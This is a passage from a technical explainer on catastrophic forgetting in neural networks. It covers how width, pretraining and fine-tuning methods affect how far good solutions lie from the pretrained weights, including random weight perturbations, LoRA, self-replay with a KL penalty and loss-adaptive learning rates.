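Ramasesh and colleagues used animals and objects from CIFAR-10 to show that how similar two tasks are depends partly on what the network has already learned. A network trained to tell two kinds of object apart forgot less when the next task was another pair of objects than when it was a pair of animals. But when the first task included both animals and objects, a second task with objects made the network forget the object classes more than the animal classes. The researchers think the first task forced the network to represent animals and objects differently, so the second task's updates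 interfered less with the animal classes. When they blended the images and labels of a dissimilar second task with those of the first in varying proportions, forgetting was worst at intermediate proportions, as in the exact solutions for linear regression.

They also found that most of the change happened in the layers nearest the output. Resetting those layers to their values from before the second task recovered much of the accuracy on the first, while resetting the layers nearest the input did little. Their tasks introduced new classes, whereas the rotated-digit tasks of Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the same classes and moved the pixels. On the rotated digits, the width of the first layer mattered most. Where extra weights help may therefore depend on the kind of task.

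### How to measure forgetting

Some of the disagreement about width comes from how forgetting is measured. Average forgetting in percentage points depends on how accurate the network was to begin with. Graldi and colleagues give the example of a network that falls from 100 to 80 percent accuracy on a task and another that falls from 40 to 30 percent. The second network loses fewer points (10 rather than 20) but a larger share of its peak accuracy (25 percent rather than 20). They therefore use the relative drop.

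Wenger and colleagues had raised the same concern about their own short runs, in which forgetting fell mainly because wider networks reached a lower peak accuracy on each task and so had less accuracy to lose. Guha and Lakshman had a similar problem with depth. On most of their datasets, forgetting fell beyond four hidden layers because networks that deep learned poorly.

This objection does not apply to the results of Mirzadeh and colleagues, whose wider networks reached a higher accuracy on each task. Their approximate relative drop, average forgetting divided by learning accuracy, falls with width from 39 to 28 percent on the digits and from 46 to 34 percent on CIFAR-100. The two groups' results may differ because Mirzadeh and colleagues tuned the training settings for each width, whereas Wenger and colleagues used the same settings for all widths.

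Neither measure corrects for chance accuracy. A network that has completely forgotten a two-class task still scores about 50 percent, so its accuracy seems to drop by only half, compared with nine tenths on a ten-class task. This distorts comparisons between benchmarks but has little effect on comparisons between widths on one benchmark. Final average accuracy, compared with the accuracy of joint training, is harder to misread because both poor learning and forgetting lower it.

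### What small image benchmarks can show

Small benchmarks are good for separating causes. A researcher can train the same network at ten widths, with several random starts each, and change only the training time or γ₀. Joint training on all the tasks takes little compute, so it is easy to check that one network could have performed them all. Without such experiments, it would have been hard to discover that the usual way of widening a network also makes its training lazier.

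These experiments are much less useful for predicting how much a given amount of width will help, because the benefit varies by dataset. With the same networks and the same five rotations, going from 32 to 65,536 hidden units cut forgetting by 11 points on digits and by 1.4 points on clothing. The benefit is clearest on rotated digits, but Wenger and colleagues rotated them by up to 180 degrees, and a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. If all the tasks share an output layer, they then contradict each other, so some forgetting is unavoidable at any width.

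Most of these networks also start from random weights and learn narrow tasks, so their first solution contains few features that a later task could use. Graldi and colleagues changed this by giving each TinyImageNet task more classes. With five tasks of two classes, extra width did not reduce forgetting, and the best γ₀ was intermediate. With five tasks of 40 classes, the network learned reusable features from the first task. At high γ₀, these features then hardly changed after the first task, and forgetting fell instead of rising. The best γ₀ was 1, and wider networks forgot less. They call this a pretraining effect because the first task served the same purpose as pretraining a large model.

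## How close to a large pretrained model the solutions to new tasks lie

Graldi and colleagues found that a first task with 40 classes gave their networks features that later tasks could reuse. Developers of large language models do this on a far larger scale, pretraining one network on a huge and varied collection of text and then fine-tuning copies of it for particular tasks. Every copy starts from the same weights, w₀, which already let the network do many of the new tasks to some degree.

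A good starting point brings solutions closer without adding weights. The earlier bound on the distance to a task's nearest solution shrinks with the loss on that task, and pretraining lowers this loss before fine-tuning begins. Starting from the same weights also limits how far apart the solutions to different tasks can be. If solutions to B and C lie 3 and 4 away from w₀, they are at most 7 apart, and 5 apart if they lie in perpendicular directions. This does not guarantee that a single setting of the weights solves both tasks.

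The early evidence came mostly from image classifiers. In 2020, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues found that two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights ended up in the same low-loss region. Vinay Ramasesh, Aitor Lewkowycz and Ethan Dyer reported in 2022 that pretrained networks forgot less of earlier tasks as the network and its pretraining dataset grew. Neither result shows how common good weight settings are around the pretrained weights w₀, because each describes only the few that training reached.

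### Random changes to the weights

*Neural Thickets* (March 2026) estimated how common they are without any training. Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola took versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They added a random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = 0.001, and tested the altered model. Solution density is the probability that such a change ε raises the model's score s by at least a margin m:

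δ(m) = P[s(w₀ + ε) ≥ s(w₀) + m]

The length of such a change is about σ√p, which is 22 for the smallest model and 179 for the largest. Relative to the length of the whole weight vector, the change is σ divided by the typical size of a weight, regardless of the number of weights. If a typical weight were 0.02, the change would be 5 percent of that length at every model size.

Gan and Isola found that none of 500 random changes to the smallest model matched or beat its original score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while 64 percent did for the largest model. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8 to 60 percent. The share also rose with model size when they counted only changes that raised the score by at least 5 percent.

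A "solution" here is only a setting that scores better than w₀, which is a much weaker requirement than near-zero loss. With a margin of zero, even a harmless change counts. The models also answered with some randomness, so if the original score came from a single run, a second run of the unaltered model would match or beat it about half the time. Much of the rise from 0 to 64 percent may therefore show only that large models better tolerate noise added to their weights. The results with a positive margin are better evidence of improvement, since a 5 percent gain is much less likely to occur by chance.

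### Changes that help one task and hurt another

Random changes can improve a model on a given task even after extensive pretraining. Pretraining minimises the average loss over many tasks, and the weights that minimise the average need not minimise the loss on any one task. Suppose a model has a single weight w and two tasks with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². The average loss is lowest at w = 0, where each task has a loss of 1. Moving to w = 0.1 lowers the first loss to 0.81 and raises the second to 1.21. Any small move from w = 0 helps one task and hurts the other, so a random one has an even chance of helping a given task.

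To test whether real models behave like this, Gan and Isola scored 500 random changes on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. They ranked the changes on each task and correlated the rankings for each pair of tasks. Their measure of specialisation, spectral discordance, is 1 minus the average correlation. It is 0 if every task ranks the changes identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. With seven tasks, it reaches its maximum of 1.17 when the tasks conflict as much as possible.

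Discordance rose steadily with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that the altered models are specialists, which improve on some tasks and get worse on others. The measure supports a slightly weaker claim, because a discordance of 1 means only that success on one task does not predict success on another, and purely random scores would also give 1.

The pattern also appeared in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. The test was to continue a straight line, and 1,000 random changes were tried under three kinds of pretraining.

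- Without pretraining, small changes barely affected the predictions, and none of them continued the line well.
- After pretraining on a mixture of sine waves, straight lines, square waves and other curves, different changes produced different continuations, and the best of them followed the line.
- After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already almost perfect, so no change could improve it.

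In this network, good settings became dense around w₀ only when the pretraining data were varied and the network had not already mastered the test task. Gan and Isola leave open whether variety is also the deciding factor in language models.

### What a vote of fifty altered models shows

If good settings are dense enough, guessing can replace training. Gan and Isola tested this with a method called RandOpt, which draws 5,000 random changes to a model's weights, scores each on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote of their answers. On Countdown, RandOpt raised the accuracy of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, from 64.8 to 85.0 percent. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, reached 69.0 and 68.5 percent with the same training compute. But they gave only one answer per question. With a vote over 50 answers, they reached about 79 percent.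 RandOpt scored close to zero on networks without pretraining, at every size.

Some of RandOpt's gain on GSM8K has little to do with ability, because a strict checker rejects a correct number if it is in the wrong place. With a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, RandOpt corrected the format of 19.0 percent of all answers and the substance of 12.3 percent, so about 60 percent of the improvement came from formatting.

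Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious doubt in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They reproduced the gains, then tested whether the gains depended on changing the weights. A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score and normally picks the word with the highest. They made many copies of the model with the same weights and, in each copy, added a fixed random number to each word's score, using a different set of numbers for each copy. They kept the same selection and voting steps.

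Altering the scores raised OLMo-3's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, against 74.7 percent for random changes to all the weights. In a comparison that followed the original procedure, the two methods did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and altering the scores was significantly better in three and significantly worse in three. Most of RandOpt's gain therefore comes from producing varied answers, choosing among the variants and voting, so it is little evidence of what lies around w₀.

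The individual altered models also gained less on new questions. For OLMo-3 on Countdown, the best one gained 11 points on the examples used to select it but only 2.4 on others. The highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, which does not carry over to new questions. On 200 new questions, models with selected changes averaged 69.7 percent, models with unselected random changes averaged 69.4 percent, and the original model scored 67.7 percent.

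Dufour and colleagues also measured how far the linear approximation from the theory of wide networks holds here. At σ = 0.001, it predicted 89.7 percent of the cases in which a change of weights altered the model's choice of next word, and at σ = 0.006 it predicted 25.3 percent. Random changes of the size that Gan and Isola used are thus small enough for a large pretrained model to respond almost linearly. Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, while the highest densities in *Neural Thickets* were at 32 billion, so larger models may still have useful structure that their method misses.

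### Averaging and adding weights

Even if a vote of 50 models does well on a task, a single network may not. If several good networks lie around the same w₀, an obvious next step is to combine their weights into one network. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced "model soups", which average the weights of several networks fine-tuned for the same task. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues combine abilities by adding together task vectors, the differences between fine-tuned and pretrained weights.

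The linear approximation shows when averaging and adding weight changes should each work. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be two changes that both fit task B, so that J_BΔ₁ = J_BΔ₂ = e_B. Their average also satisfies this equation, so it fits B too. Now let Δ_B fit only B and Δ_C fit only C. Averaging them corrects only half of each error, while adding them applies both corrections in full. But adding Δ_C also changes B's outputs by J_BΔ_C, the same interference that causes forgetting. Adding task vectors therefore works to the extent that the tasks do not interfere, and only while the combined change is small enough for the approximation to hold.

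Averaging the weight changes that RandOpt selects improves accuracy much less than voting does. When Dufour and colleagues averaged the 50 best changes for OLMo-3, mean accuracy over seven tasks rose by 0.6 points, compared with about 10 for voting. In the linear picture, averaging changes gains only the mean of their individual gains, which was about 2 points on Countdown.

Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026), in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, found a better way to combine many random changes to a model's weights into one. If each of 50 changes contains a small helpful part that they all share and a large random part, averaging them keeps the shared part and shrinks the random part by a factor of √50, or about 7. Scaling the average back up to the length of a single change then makes its helpful part up to 7 times larger than in any one of them.

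This depends on the changes having something in common, so they tested for it in 25 combinations of model and task by repeatedly splitting the 50 best changes into random halves and comparing them. The average direction was reproducible in only 10 combinations. In all 25, however, the changes varied mainly along a small set of directions, and these sets were more similar between halves than chance would predict. Their method gives more weight to changes that align with the group's direction, takes a step of a chosen length, and accepts the result only if it also helps on examples not used to produce it.

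The resulting single network gained 8.1 points on average across five models and five tasks. The table gives percent accuracy on two of the tasks.

| Task and model | Pretrained model | Best single random change | Merged change | Vote of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 10.4 | 36.9 | 58.4 |
| Countdown, OLMo-3 7B | 64.8 | 74.4 | 78.9 | 85.0 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1 8B | 10.8 | 10.7 | 42.3 | 63.6 |
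| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 3B | 79.8 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 87.1 |
| GSM8K, OLMo-3 7B | 82.9 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 89.5 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1 8B | 79.8 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 86.7 |

The merged networks give stronger evidence than the votes do that a single better set of weights exists near the pretrained weights. The improvement is large on Countdown and 1 to 3 points on GSM8K. None of these networks reaches near-zero loss on its task, and each was built for a single task, so the table does not show solutions to several tasks at once.

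### How few numbers fine-tuning needs

The search for better settings is easier if it can ignore most directions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples can be enough to tune hundreds of millions of weights. They restricted the weights to the form

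w = w₀ + Pz

where P is a fixed random matrix and training adjusts only the short list of numbers z. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the length z needs for this to work about as well as full fine-tuning. For common pretrained language models it was very low.

A random slice through w₀ generally meets the solution set of a task with n equations only if the slice has at least n dimensions, so fitting arbitrary labels for 1,000 examples would need a z with about 1,000 entries. If far fewer are enough, the labels must follow a pattern that the pretrained network can already nearly produce.

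Researchers have since needed far fewer parameters. *Neural Thickets* cites a 2026 experiment in which updating 13 parameters was enough to learn mathematical reasoning tasks. According to *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026), learning from rewards needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than learning from worked examples.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, first studied the effect of such small updates in a network fine-tuned with LoRA. This common method leaves the pretrained weights fixed and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices. They split the resulting change in activations into an average over all inputs and a remainder that varies by input. The average alone preserved 85 percent of the gain in accuracy, and the remainder alone preserved 61 percent.

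They then trained only the constant part, one vector per layer that the network adds to its activations for every input. Over 17 tasks and 18 language models, average accuracy was 0.620 before adaptation, 0.746 with the vectors, 0.745 with LoRA and 0.718 after training all the weights. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the vectors had about 40,000 parameters and LoRA had 9.2 million. Because the vectors are the same for every input, any distinction the adapted network makes between inputs must come from computations that the pretrained network can already perform.

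The method should therefore fail for abilities that pretraining has not yet built, and Gröger and colleagues tested this on versions of OLMo-2 saved during pretraining. After 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 0.2 percent of the main pretraining stage, the vectors raised accuracy on text classification from 0.57 to 0.86. On science questions and several other kinds of task, an adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until about 105 billion tokens. With LoRA, the model saved at 9 billion tokens could write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, but with the vectors it could write in only 7 or 8. At 105 billion tokens the two methods were about equal. So nearby solutions appear during pretraining, at different times for different tasks, while the size of the network stays the same.

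### Nearby solutions in different directions

These vectors can also be used to measure the region around a solution directly. Gröger and colleagues trained vectors for nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or returning the last word of the input, and then scaled and rotated them. The vectors kept at least 90 percent of their gain when they were between 0.80 and 1.34 times their trained length, or when they pointed up to 34 degrees away from their trained direction. For four of the behaviours, they also rotated the vector towards the one trained for another behaviour, and the limit was then only 13 degrees.

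Vectors for the same behaviour from different training runs were well connected. The worst point on the straight line between two of them typically kept 99 percent of the gain, much as Neyshabur and colleagues had found for whole networks. Good settings for different tasks thus lie around one pretrained model but in different directions, and moving from one towards another fairly quickly loses the ability on the first task.

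Random changes to the weights find such a region more often when the region is larger. Gröger and colleagues drew 300 random changes, kept the 20 that scored highest, and counted how many still beat the original model on new examples. On GSM8K, at least one did in 12 of the 18 models, and on average about one in five of the selected changes did. For the nine behaviours, the search found lasting improvements in only 8 models. It found none in the quarter of cases with the smallest regions, and some in 17 percent of the quarter with the largest. The density of solutions around pretrained weights is therefore substantial for some tasks and close to zero for others.

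### When starting nearby helps and when it does harm

Even when a solution lies near w₀, it may do well only on the examples used for fine-tuning. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, worked this out exactly for linear models. Suppose pretraining ends at the weights w₀ and the weights w_B would be right for every input of the new task. Fine-tuning to zero loss changes only the directions that the training inputs cover, so the expected squared error on new inputs is

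‖Σ^{1/2} P⊥ (w_B − w₀)‖²

Here P⊥ keeps only the directions missing from the training inputs, and Σ, the covariance of the inputs, measures how much new inputs vary along each direction.

Suppose a linear model with two weights is pretrained to (1, 5), then fine-tuned on examples whose second input is always zero. If the correct weights are (3, 5), fine-tuning finds them, and the model is correct on every input. If the correct weights are (1, 7), the model already fits the examples, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the model is wrong by 2 on the input (0, 1). In both cases, the correct weights are at a distance of 2 from the pretrained ones. Pretraining helps most when it has already found the correct weights in the directions that the new data do not cover.

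In a network with more than one layer, fine-tuning can also damage what pretraining learned. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains a new output layer and freezes the rest of the network. Across ten image datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 85 percent accuracy on images like those in the training set, compared with 83 percent for linear probing. On images from a different source, full fine-tuning averaged 59 percent and linear probing 66 percent.

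Their explanation applies to a network with output v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). In this example, the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has found the ideal features b₁ = b₂ = 1. The new output weight v starts at 0, and the only fine-tuning example is (1, 0) with label 1. Linear probing trains only v and raises it to 1, which makes the network correct for every input. Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together. With very small steps, it stops at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27, which fits the example exactly. But b₂ receives no gradient and stays at 1, so the output for (0, 1) is 0.79 instead of 1.

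The fine-tuned solution lies 0.83 from the starting weights, closer than the linear probing solution, which lies 1 away. Both have zero training loss, but the fine-tuned solution does worse on new inputs.

The damage happens because the features change while the output weight v is still wrong. If v starts at its correct value of 1, the training error is already zero and the weights don't change. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the output layer first and then the whole network. This scored 1 point higher than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points higher on unfamiliar ones, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less. Ordinary fine-tuning could still beat linear probing, which trains only the output layer, on the new source if the pretrained features were poor or the two sources were very similar.

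A task may need a feature that pretraining never learned, so probing first is not always best. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyse a network that has learned all but one of the features a task requires and has one spare hidden unit with weights close to zero. They let the output weights adjust much faster than the hidden ones. A hidden unit then changes direction at a rate inversely proportional to the square of its length. A unit of length 0.01 turns 10,000 times as fast as one of length 1, so the spare unit learns the new feature while the other units hardly move.

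The number of examples this takes grows in proportion to the number of inputs and does not depend on how many features the network already has. A network that starts from random weights needs more examples. Training the output layer first and then the whole network does not reach zero error on new inputs in this setting, because the old units' output weights adjust to make up for the missing feature. The proof assumes that the features are perpendicular and that pretraining has recovered the old ones exactly.

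There is some evidence that large pretrained networks have spare capacity for new tasks. In *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet and found that the largest gradients fell mostly on small weights. They measured this by dividing the typical size of the 0.01 percent of weights with the largest gradients by the size of the largest weight among the 80 percent with the smallest gradients. In the layers they examined, the ratio was 0.04 to 0.20 for a small network and 0.009 to 0.07 for a large one. The larger network thus adapted more through its small weights, which probably matter less to what it has already learned.

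Zhou and colleagues used this to design a training method that updates only small weights, and it moved the network a shorter distance in total. Ordinary fine-tuning can update weights of any size. In one of their classifiers, some of the 0.001 percent of weights with the largest gradients were outside the smallest tenth of all weights, so some of the strongest updates fell on larger weights, which may hold pretrained features.

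## What language models forget when they are fine-tuned

Few large language models are over-parameterised for the text they learned from. Developers who want the lowest loss for a given amount of computing pretrain on about 7 to 20 tokens per weight. Those who want a small model that is cheap to run may use up to 60,000, according to *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Each token adds at least one equation, so such a model cannot reach a near-perfect fit to its pretraining text. In some of their experiments, Marek and colleagues stopped pretraining small models at a loss of 3.2 per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 4 percent for the correct next token. Larger models do much better, but some loss always remains on new text because many words can follow the same opening.

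Fine-tuning sets are usually much smaller than pretraining sets. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens, about 146 per weight, and then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text, about one for every 20 weights. If each token counts as one equation, the mathematical text constrains only 5 percent of the model's dimensions, but the pretraining text already supplies far more equations than there are weights. The pretraining task therefore has no zero-loss surface along which the weights could move freely. It has a solution set only if solutions are defined by a loss threshold near the level that pretraining reached.

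### How much room pretraining leaves

Marek and colleagues describe the remaining room in bits instead of dimensions. They cite estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They pretrained such a model on 100 billion tokens, or hundreds of gigabytes of text, which is about 17,000 tokens per weight. The model must therefore keep only a statistical trace of nearly all that text, and anything new it learns has to displace something already stored.

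To show the shortage directly, they trained a small model to convergence on mixtures of English and Spanish in varying proportions. Even with this joint training, no mixture gave a low loss on both languages.

Two pretrained models, one trained on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, were fine-tuned on Spanish with a penalty for changing their predictions on old text. The first learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The second could only improve at Spanish by getting worse at English, and the balance between the two depended on the strength of the penalty.

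This comparison has a weakness, because a model that has seen little text also has less to forget. Marek and colleagues therefore pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss before fine-tuning them. The larger models still forgot less, and under a strong penalty the smallest ones failed to reach the target loss on Spanish within 100 passes through the data. This is the best evidence in language models for a version of the 2016 claim, although the benefit comes from the capacity left over after pretraining. The largest model in most of these experiments had 46 million weights, and the researchers inferred spare capacity from model size and loss without measuring how much information the models stored.

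### Replaying the model's own text

The penalty in these experiments is a form of replay. Developers often cannot replay pretraining text, because the companies that trained the model have not released it. But a language model can write text that resembles its training data, so Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model before fine-tuning and sampled from it. The fine-tuned model then minimised

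L = L_new + λ × KL(frozen model ‖ fine-tuned model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the frozen copy's. If the copy gives two possible words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the new model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.08. It is zero only if the probabilities match.

A simpler version treats each sampled word as the correct answer and trains on it in the usual way. This gives the same gradient on average, but the updates are noisier because each sample pushes the model towards only one word.

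Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematical text taught the 205-million-weight model the new material but raised its loss on the old. LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning. The divergence penalty led to the least forgetting, and using the model's own samples worked as well as using real pretraining text. In a smaller test, a model with 2 million weights learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Ordinary training destroyed its accuracy on each earlier task, while replaying self-generated examples preserved its accuracy on all of them.

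Marek and colleagues also tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a released model with about a billion weights that Meta had already trained to answer requests. Given only the marker for the start of a text, the model wrote passages typical of pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial or an account of the origins of Cinderella. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The divergence penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether the replayed text came from the model itself or from the training data of a different model, OLMo 3. Ordinary training on the OLMo 3 text caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because that text was new to Llama.

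These networks are joint solutions if the definition allows a positive loss, because their predictions on old text hardly change and they perform well on the new task. The penalty constrains their outputs but not how far their weights move, so the experiments do not show how close those solutions are.

Replay also lets developers train faster. Marek and colleagues used it with a high learning rate and saw little forgetting. Without replay, lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting up to a point, but a tenfold reduction meant roughly ten times as many steps.

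### Longer pretraining and fragile weights

A model pretrained on more text is usually better before fine-tuning, but it can be worse afterwards. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. The model had improved steadily throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was 3 percent worse at following instructions and 2 percent worse on science questions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The 3-trillion-token version was about as good as one pretrained on only 1.5 trillion.

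The saved versions came from one training run with a falling learning rate, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens each, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, it did more damage the longer the model had been trained. Ordinary fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. Moving the weights a given distance can therefore be harmless early in pretraining but harmful later, which fits the rise in curvature that Kalra and colleagues measured in OLMo-2.

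A linear network with two layers shows how this can happen. Its output is W₁W₂x, and pretraining should make W₁W₂ equal a target matrix whose singular values are the strengths of the features. From a small starting point, gradient descent learns the features in order from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². It also makes the weights larger, so that noise of variance γ² in each of the d × d entries of both matrices adds a further 2dγ²σ to the expected loss. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 through noise, so it helps overall. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by only 0.04 and adds 0.1, so if this much noise will be added later, it is better to stop pretraining before the network learns that feature.

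Fine-tuning does similar damage in this model. It can change only the features that pretraining has already learned, because a feature with zero strength stays at zero. Suppose the best strength for some feature is 1 on the old task and 3 on the new task. If pretraining stops before learning the feature, the old task's loss from it is 1. If pretraining learns the feature and fine-tuning moves it to 3, that loss is 4.

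The linear network has enough weights for either task, but the two tasks contradict each other, so lack of capacity cannot explain its forgetting. Marek and colleagues attribute forgetting in heavily pretrained models to lack of capacity, while Springer and colleagues attribute it to growing sensitivity. In real models, both probably increase with the number of tokens per weight, and neither set of experiments fully separates them.

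Springer and colleagues found no such decline in a version of OLMo with 7 billion weights, pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with roughly 3,000 for the smaller model. Larger models may reach the same point later. Meta pretrained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per weight, so the question matters for models already in use. Even in the small models, a lower learning rate during fine-tuning could postpone the decline, though sometimes the models then learned the new task less well.

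### A learning rate that depends on the loss

Another way to limit forgetting is to take smaller steps when a step is likely to do the most harm. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, derived a limit on how much a single step of gradient descent can raise the loss on old data:

rise in old loss ≤ C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

Here η is the learning rate, L is the current loss on the batch of new examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. For small steps the first term dominates.

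The proof first bounds the effect of a step on any old example by the length of that example's gradient times the length of the step. The step is η times the gradient on the new batch, so that gradient must be bounded too. For cross-entropy, it is the sensitivity of the network's outputs multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between these probabilities add up to at most √(2L), where L is the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, the total difference is 1.98 and the bound is 3.03. At a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01, the total difference is 0.02 and the bound is 0.14.

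The second case shows how loose the limit can be when the loss is low. The limit also ignores the angle between the old and new gradients, so it is the same whether two tasks conflict directly or do not interfere at all. The cross-task kernel contains this information, but calculating it requires old data, while the limit needs only the current loss, which the developer already has.

Prashant and colleagues used it to set the learning rate to κ/√L, where κ is a constant and L is the batch's loss. This keeps the first term the same at every step. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1, and a batch with a loss of 0.25 gets twice as much. In practice they smooth the loss over recent batches and cap the learning rate. Their limit on total forgetting still grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it gives no guarantee for a long run.

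They tested the FINCH schedule on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B. Each model learned three tasks that pretraining had prepared it poorly for: instructions in Galician, university chemistry questions, and the biographies of 200 invented authors. They measured forgetting as the average change in accuracy on four general tests. The table gives results for the biographies, with accuracy in percent and forgetting in percentage points.

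| Method | Qwen3-4B, new task | Qwen3-4B, change on old tests | Llama-3-8B, new task | Llama-3-8B, change on old tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Small fixed learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Penalty on distance from the old weights | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
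| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

FINCH matched ordinary fine-tuning on the new task and forgot about as little as training at a small fixed rate. Summed across all six combinations of model and task, scores on the old tests fell by 61.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.9 with FINCH, which gives the reported average reduction of 93 percent. Gains cancel losses in both sums, so the reduction in a particular case can be larger or smaller. In the invented-author task, FINCH also cut Qwen3-4B's drop on a truthfulness test from 13.9 to 2.6 points, but the model's stated confidence still became a worse guide to whether it was right.

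The theorem may not explain why the schedule works, because it covers plain gradient descent and the experiments used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so a high loss does not by itself produce a long step. This may be why limiting the length of the gradient, which Prashant and colleagues also tried, did little to reduce forgetting until the limit was so strict that the model learned less. The schedule may help mainly by keeping the steps small while the model is furthest from the new data. Prashant and colleagues tested no models with more than 8 billion weights.

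### Predicting which facts survive

A developer may want to know before fine-tuning whether a particular fact will survive it. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested whether the linear approximation can predict this. In most of their experiments they taught a model 320 invented associations, picked 64 of them to protect, and then taught it 128 new ones. They defined a fact's margin as the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer, and counted the fact as forgotten if its margin fell below zero.

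Before the main runs, the researchers nudged the weights in eight directions at several points along a trial run and recorded how each margin responded. A linear model built from these measurements predicted the effects of other small nudges with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 in language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. But when they used it to make five predictions about forgetting, which they registered in advance, all five failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times as large as the largest nudge they had checked.

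They had more success with an upper limit on the chance that a run destroys a fact:

P(forgotten) ≤ exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)))

Here a is the fact's smallest margin during the trial run, minus a small safety allowance. V estimates the variance that random batches add to the margin, and c is the most that one step can add to that noise. R measures how much the fact's responses to a nudge change over the run, so it would be zero if the linear model stayed exact. For a = 1, V = 0.1 and c = 0.1, the limit is 2 percent if R is 0 and 22 percent if R is 0.4. If R is as large as a, the formula gives no guarantee.

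Su and Zhang checked this limit in 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed. A simplified version, which sets R to zero, guaranteed that 81 percent of the eligible facts would survive, with a chance of forgetting below 5 percent. It failed in 14 combinations, on 34 facts that all had R at least as large as a. The complete formula held in every combination but could guarantee only 24 percent of the facts. In repeated runs, the model forgot none of these facts across 34,256 pairs of a fact and a run.

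The researchers noticed the role of R only after seeing part of the data, then registered two further studies with 43 new combinations. The complete formula held in all 43. The simplified one failed on only three facts in these studies, so the evidence about where failures occur comes mostly from the earlier runs. All runs used LoRA with plain gradient descent and lasted 40 or 80 steps. With Adam, responses to a nudge stopped scaling with its size after about ten steps, so the method may not work for fine-tuning as it is usually done.

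### Lost behaviour and lost representations

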